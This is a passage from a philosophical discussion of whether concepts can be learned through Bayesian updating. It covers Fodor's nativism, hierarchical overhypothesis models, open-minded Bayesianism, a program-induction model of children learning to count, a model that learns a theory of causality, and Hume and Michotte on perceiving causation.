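This is a good answer to Fodor, but it attributes little of concept learning to conditionalization. On Perfors's account, the learner gains a concept by generating a hypothesis, and Bayes's theorem applies to the hypotheses she has already generated.

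### Learning without testing

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, dispute the argument's first premise. They point out that people learn phone numbers without guessing the number and then looking for evidence. Similarly, someone can acquire the concept of a black swan just by seeing one for the first time, and a logic student can acquire the concept of a valid argument from a teacher's definition.

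They also think testing can lead to a new concept without circularity. A dancer who missed a class watches the others perform a long routine, corrects her idea of it bit by bit, and finally notices the one move she had left out. She is certain of the whole sequence before she first puts it together in her mind, so she did not need the finished concept to gather the evidence for it.

These concepts all have parts. Margolis and Laurence describe how a child could acquire a primitive concept, which has none. She sees zebras and forms a new mental symbol for them. She links the symbol to their shape, stripes and way of moving, and assumes that the animals share some hidden nature. A painted horse may bring the symbol to mind, but she will stop judging it to be a zebra when she finds out about the paint. The symbol therefore stands for zebras, not for all striped things.

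Fodor objected that this child learns a theory about zebras, and that the concept just comes along with it. He added that someone might even acquire the theory from a blow to the head. Margolis and Laurence answer that such odd cases do not help Fodor, because he had claimed that nobody can learn any concept. He would have to show that the child who watches real zebras isn't learning either.

The child starts with a good deal, including the ability to see stripes and a readiness to treat animals as having hidden natures. At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler proposed an even earlier starting point, in which babies redescribe what they see using about sixteen spatial notions, such as "up", "contact" and "container". On her account, their first idea of an animal is of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. If any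 of these accounts is right, Fodor was wrong about learning, and people don't acquire all their concepts by Bayesian updating.

### Having a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, question whether people either have a concept or lack it. They argue that the human mind, given enough memory and time, could carry out any computation, as a general-purpose computer can. If concepts are computations, learning cannot add to the concepts a mind could in principle express. It can change how much information a person needs in order to arrive at one:

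degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the part the learner must get from outside. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with four word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*.

| Word processor | Information the user must supply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary keyboard | about 587,000 bits |
| An unlabelled button for each sentence | about 36,000 bits |
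| An unlabelled button for each chapter | about 57 bits |
| One button for the whole book | one click |

The figure for chapters comes from the 19! possible orders of nineteen buttons, since the base-2 logarithm of 19! is about 57. By this measure, the program with a button for each sentence already contains 94% of the book.

Because real minds also have limited memory, learning can extend what a person is able to think. Suppose someone can combine at most five symbols at a time, and a concept needs six. If she groups the six into two chunks of three and names each chunk, she can form the concept by combining the two names.

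Rule and Piantadosi use the same measure to connect concept learning with updating. Picking out a hypothesis with probability P takes −log₂ P bits. If evidence raises a hypothesis's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the learner needs one bit to select it instead of ten. On this view, she has partly acquired a concept by conditionalizing, which Fodor said was impossible.

This cannot be right for a single judgment. When the walker at dusk heard the animal bark, her credence that it was a cat fell to zero, so the information needed to select "cat" became infinite, but she did not lose the concept of a cat. Rule and Piantadosi could answer that possession depends on how easily a person arrives at the concept across many situations, which one bark hardly affects. The relevant updating would then be about which concepts tend to be useful. Even so, as Wu points out, a concept's becoming easy to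 select does not explain where its content came from.

### What bags of marbles teach about the next bag

Bayesians have a well-developed account of learning at this more general level. Nelson Goodman imagined someone who empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each bag contains marbles of only one colour. She then draws one black marble from another bag in the stack and concludes that the rest of the marbles in that bag are black too. She relies on what Goodman called an overhypothesis, that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour.

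Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how she could learn this by conditionalizing. Their model uses two numbers to describe the stack. The average share of black marbles is β, and α measures how mixed each bag tends to be. If she has drawn n marbles from a bag and m of them were black, then

P(next is black) = (α × β + m) / (α + n).

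Let β be 0.5. After one black marble, the probability that the next is black is 0.95 if α is 0.1, but only 0.55 if α is 10.

Suppose she doesn't know which of these two values is right and thinks them equally likely. After drawing one black marble from a bag, she would have a credence of 0.75 that the next one is black. Instead, she first draws two marbles from each of ten other bags, and each time the two match. A match is 1.75 times as probable if α is 0.1 as it is under the other value, so ten matches favour 0.1 by 1.75^10, or about 269 to 1. If she then draws one black marble from a new bag, her credence that the next will be black is 0.95. She has learned from the earlier bags how much to conclude from one marble, though not which colour to expect in the new bag.

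People generalize some features more readily than others. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues model, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was obese and had brown skin. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but were much less willing to conclude that most were obese. Young children come to expect things with the same name to have the same shape, even if their colours differ. They seem to learn this expectation, because laboratory training can produce it earlier than usual.

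This is the best case in which updating explains how people think about kinds in general. It shows how someone could learn which respects of similarity matter, a question that the attention weights in exemplar models raised. But the learner begins with the colours, the division into bags, and a prior over α and β. Kemp and colleagues suggest adding levels until the assumptions at the top are simple or general enough to be plausibly innate, but more levels would not supply the colours. Carey (2011) similarly complains, in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, that psychologists' research on how people learn categories does not explain where the features come from.

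However, the assumptions a modeller builds in need not be innate. Models of vision often include a prior belief that light comes from above, which helps people tell bumps from dents. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (Colombo, 2017) describes an experiment in which people could touch the shapes they saw, and the shapes felt as they would if the light came from one side. People's assumption about the light shifted towards that side, and the change carried over to a different task.

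### Making room for a new hypothesis

A person can also come across a hypothesis she has never considered at any level. Suppose a doctor's patient has lost his sense of smell. Before the doctor heard about this symptom, her credence was 0.6 that he had flu, 0.3 that he had a cold, and 0.1 that he had something else. She then reads about a disease she had never heard of.

Conditionalization cannot add the new disease to her existing hypotheses. Listing it with a credence of zero would not help, because conditionalizing would leave the credence at zero.

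In 2016, the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a second rule for such cases. Their "open-minded" Bayesian always keeps a catch-all hypothesis that none of the named hypotheses is true. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes its probability from the catch-all and leaves the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. The doctor might move 0.04 from "something else" to the new disease, which leaves flu twice as probable as a cold. She can then apply Bayes's theorem to the symptom.

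| Disease | Prior | Likelihood of losing smell | Product | Share among named diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.36 |
| Cold | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.36 |
| New disease | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.024 | 0.29 |

The new disease's probability relative to the other named diseases rises from 4% to 29%, although the doctor knew about the symptom before she heard of the disease. She can't calculate a full posterior, because nobody knows how likely the symptom would be if the cause were something unheard of. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore do not require precise probabilities for the catch-all hypothesis.

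The rule about ratios is reasonable only if learning of the disease tells the doctor nothing about flu and colds. It also doesn't explain why she should move 0.04 rather than 0.01, and it applies only once she has the new concept, which she got from a journal. Open-minded Bayesians can explain how an agent makes room for a new idea, but they need some other account of how anyone came up with it.

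### Learning to count

Number is a good test because changes in what children know about it are well documented. Many children can recite the number words up to "ten" before they know what most of them mean. If someone asks such a child for three toys, she may give a handful. She first learns what "one" means, then "two" some months later, and "three" later still. Soon after, she understands how counting gives the size of a set.

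In 2012 Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman modelled this sequence. Their learner looks for a short computer program that takes a set of things and returns a number word. The modellers supplied fifteen basic operations for building such programs.

| Type | Operations |
|---|---|
| Size | Test whether a set has one member, two members or three members |
| Sets | Combine two sets, find their overlap, remove one set from another, pick out a single member |
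| Logic | And, or, not, if |
| Number words | Give the next word, give the previous word, test whether two words are the same |
| Recursion | Run the whole program again on another set |

Shorter programs have higher priors, and recursion lowers a program's prior further. The evidence consists of sets paired with number words. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, as in adults' speech to children.

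After a little evidence, the most probable program answers "one" for a single thing and gives no answer for anything else. More evidence favours a program that also has a test for "two", and then one that adds "three". To continue in this way, the program would have to get longer with each number. At some point a recursive program that covers every word on the list becomes more probable:

- If the set has one member, answer "one".
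- Otherwise, remove one member, run this program on the rest, and answer with the number word after that result.

Given three toys, the program removes one and starts again with two. It removes another and starts again with one toy, and the answer for one toy is "one". The answer for two toys is therefore the next word, "two", and the answer for three is "three".

The model reproduces the order in which children learn, including the sudden jump at the end. But it was also presented as an example of what Susan Carey calls bootstrapping, in which a child gains concepts she could not have expressed before. Carey thinks number words start out as placeholders with hardly any meaning, and that children give them meaning by noticing that adding one thing to a set is like moving one word along the counting list.

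Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in 2013 that nothing of this kind happens in the model. It combines operations it already had and uses evidence to choose among the combinations, as Fodor said learners do. They also doubted that it describes how children learn. The modellers had chosen the fifteen operations in advance, and children count by going up the list of number words as they point at things, not by repeatedly taking one away. Finally, as in the problem of green and grue, evidence about sets of up to ten things does not show whether the numbers continue after ten, stop there or start again from the beginning.

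Wu observes that whether the model explains how children acquire number concepts depends on what counts as having one. If having a concept only requires being able to build it from what she already has, the learner had it from the start. If it requires being able to use the concept, she acquires it, since at first she can't say how many toys are in a set of six and later she can. The second standard is closer to what parents and teachers mean by learning to count. By that standard the model explains a lot, but it relies on the fifteen operations and a random search through their combinations, as well as on updating.

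### A symbol that comes to mean intervention

The operations in the counting model have meanings before any learning starts. *Learning a Theory of Causality* (Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a learner that starts with a meaningless symbol, A. The learner observes events in several separate systems and compares theories, each a set of general laws that might hold in every system. Some of these laws contain A.

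One such law is that anything with property A does not depend on anything else in its system. Another might link A to something the learner can perceive, such as a hand touching the thing. Suppose the learner knows that a barometer's needle falls on only 5% of days when the air pressure isn't low. On three such days a hand touches the needle, and it falls each time. If the needle still depends on the pressure, the probability of three falls is 0.05^3, or 0.000125. If a touched needle no longer depends on the pressure and is equally likely to go up or down, the probability is 0.5^3, or 0.125. The three falls are therefore a thousand times more probable under the laws about A.

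Once the learner accepts these laws, A works like the idea of an intervention. It marks when the learner should delete the arrows into a variable, as the sailor did when she pushed the needle down. The laws apply to every system, so the learner can use evidence from all the systems to learn them, but only evidence from a particular system to learn how that system works. Goodman and colleagues found that the learner often reached the right general theory before it had worked out the individual systems, which they call the "blessing of abstraction".

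The modellers built in several things:

- a logical language for stating laws, which includes the symbol A
- the idea that one event can depend on another with some probability
- the division of experience into events and systems
- a prior over possible theories
- detectors for perceptual cues, such as signs of agency, one object launching another, or the learner's own actions having an effect.

This model is the strongest evidence that a Bayesian learner can acquire causal content. The sailor could handle interventions by conditionalizing only because she already understood what it is to push a needle down, and Goodman and colleagues show how a learner could acquire part of that understanding. They do not show that updating changes what any hypothesis means. The learner assigns credences to whole theories, whose laws stay the same throughout, and A gets its role from whichever theory the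 learner comes to accept. The learner also starts with the idea that one thing can depend on another, which is a large part of the idea of a cause.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a role is enough to give a symbol meaning. Some think that students learn what "mass" means by learning laws that relate mass to force and acceleration, but Fodor rejected theories of this kind. The detectors may help give A meaning, since they connect it to things the learner perceives as well as to other symbols. According to Gopnik, psychologists who study how children learn about causes have stressed agency, mechanism, association or probabilistic models. This model combines cues of agency with probabilistic inference.

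### Hume on necessity

Cheng takes the general idea of producing or preventing an effect to be innate, and her theory of causal power is about how people judge the strength of a particular cause. Goodman and colleagues try to explain how someone could learn what an intervention is. Hume asked where people get the idea that an effect has to follow its cause.

Hume thought people could not get the idea of causal power by watching a single event. When one billiard ball hits another, an observer sees one movement and then a second. If she could see a power in the first ball that made the second one move, she could predict the result without having watched a collision before. Hume thought she could not find the idea in her own will either. Someone who has just become paralysed may try to move an arm exactly as before and be surprised when nothing happens, so people have to learn from experience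 what their will can do.

Hume concluded that the idea of necessity is a copy of a feeling. Seeing many similar collisions between billiard balls reveals nothing new about them, but it leads the observer to feel her mind pass from the first ball's approach to the second ball's movement.

Wu argues that Goodman and colleagues' model does not explain why a connection between two events seems compelling, although their learner knows which interventions change an outcome. Correct predictions can't show whether the model needs to explain this, because a learner with the feeling Hume described and one without it could make the same predictions.

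### Seeing one thing push another

Experiments on perception count against part of Hume's argument. In the 1940s the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a small shape that moved up to another and stopped, after which the second moved off. People saw the first shape push the second if the second moved at once, but they saw two separate movements if there was a short delay. Psychologists call the first kind of event "launching".

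Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble reported in 1987 that infants reacted more strongly to the reversal of a launching event, in which one object appears to push another, than to the reversal of a similar event with a delay. Reversing a launch swaps which object pushes and which is pushed, so the infants may have noticed the change of roles. In 2013 Martin Rolfs and colleagues found that adults who had watched many launches became less likely to see an ambiguous event as a launch, but only if it appeared at the same place on the retina as the earlier launches. A deliberate judgment about causes would not depend on where the image fell on the retina, so the visual system itself seems to register launching.

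It seems that a single collision can look causal, which Hume denied. But this does not mean that people see a power that makes the effect necessary, because Michotte's shapes did not push each other and people saw a push anyway. The infants' reactions also do not show what, if anything, the events felt like to them. Hume could give up his claim that the impression of a push takes many repetitions and still accept that it comes from the observer.

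The barometer suggests that a theory of causal concepts need not explain Hume's feeling. A sailor who has seen the needle fall before a hundred storms will expect a storm when it falls again, and her mind will pass from one to the other as easily as it does with billiard balls, but she still denies that the needle causes storms. Conversely, a researcher can conclude that smoking causes cancer decades later without having any such feeling. Hume's rules for correcting hasty causal judgments might explain why the sailor doesn't think the needle is a cause, but then the rules, rather than the feeling, separate causes from mere signs.

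Hume's demand is therefore too strong as a condition on having the concept of a cause. Someone who can tell which interventions would change the weather, and which would only move a barometer's needle, has a concept that serves most of the purposes people need it for. The demand is reasonable for a theory of how causes appear to people, since a push looks different from two movements in a row. Goodman and colleagues' learner does not help explain that difference, because the modellers built in its detector for launching.
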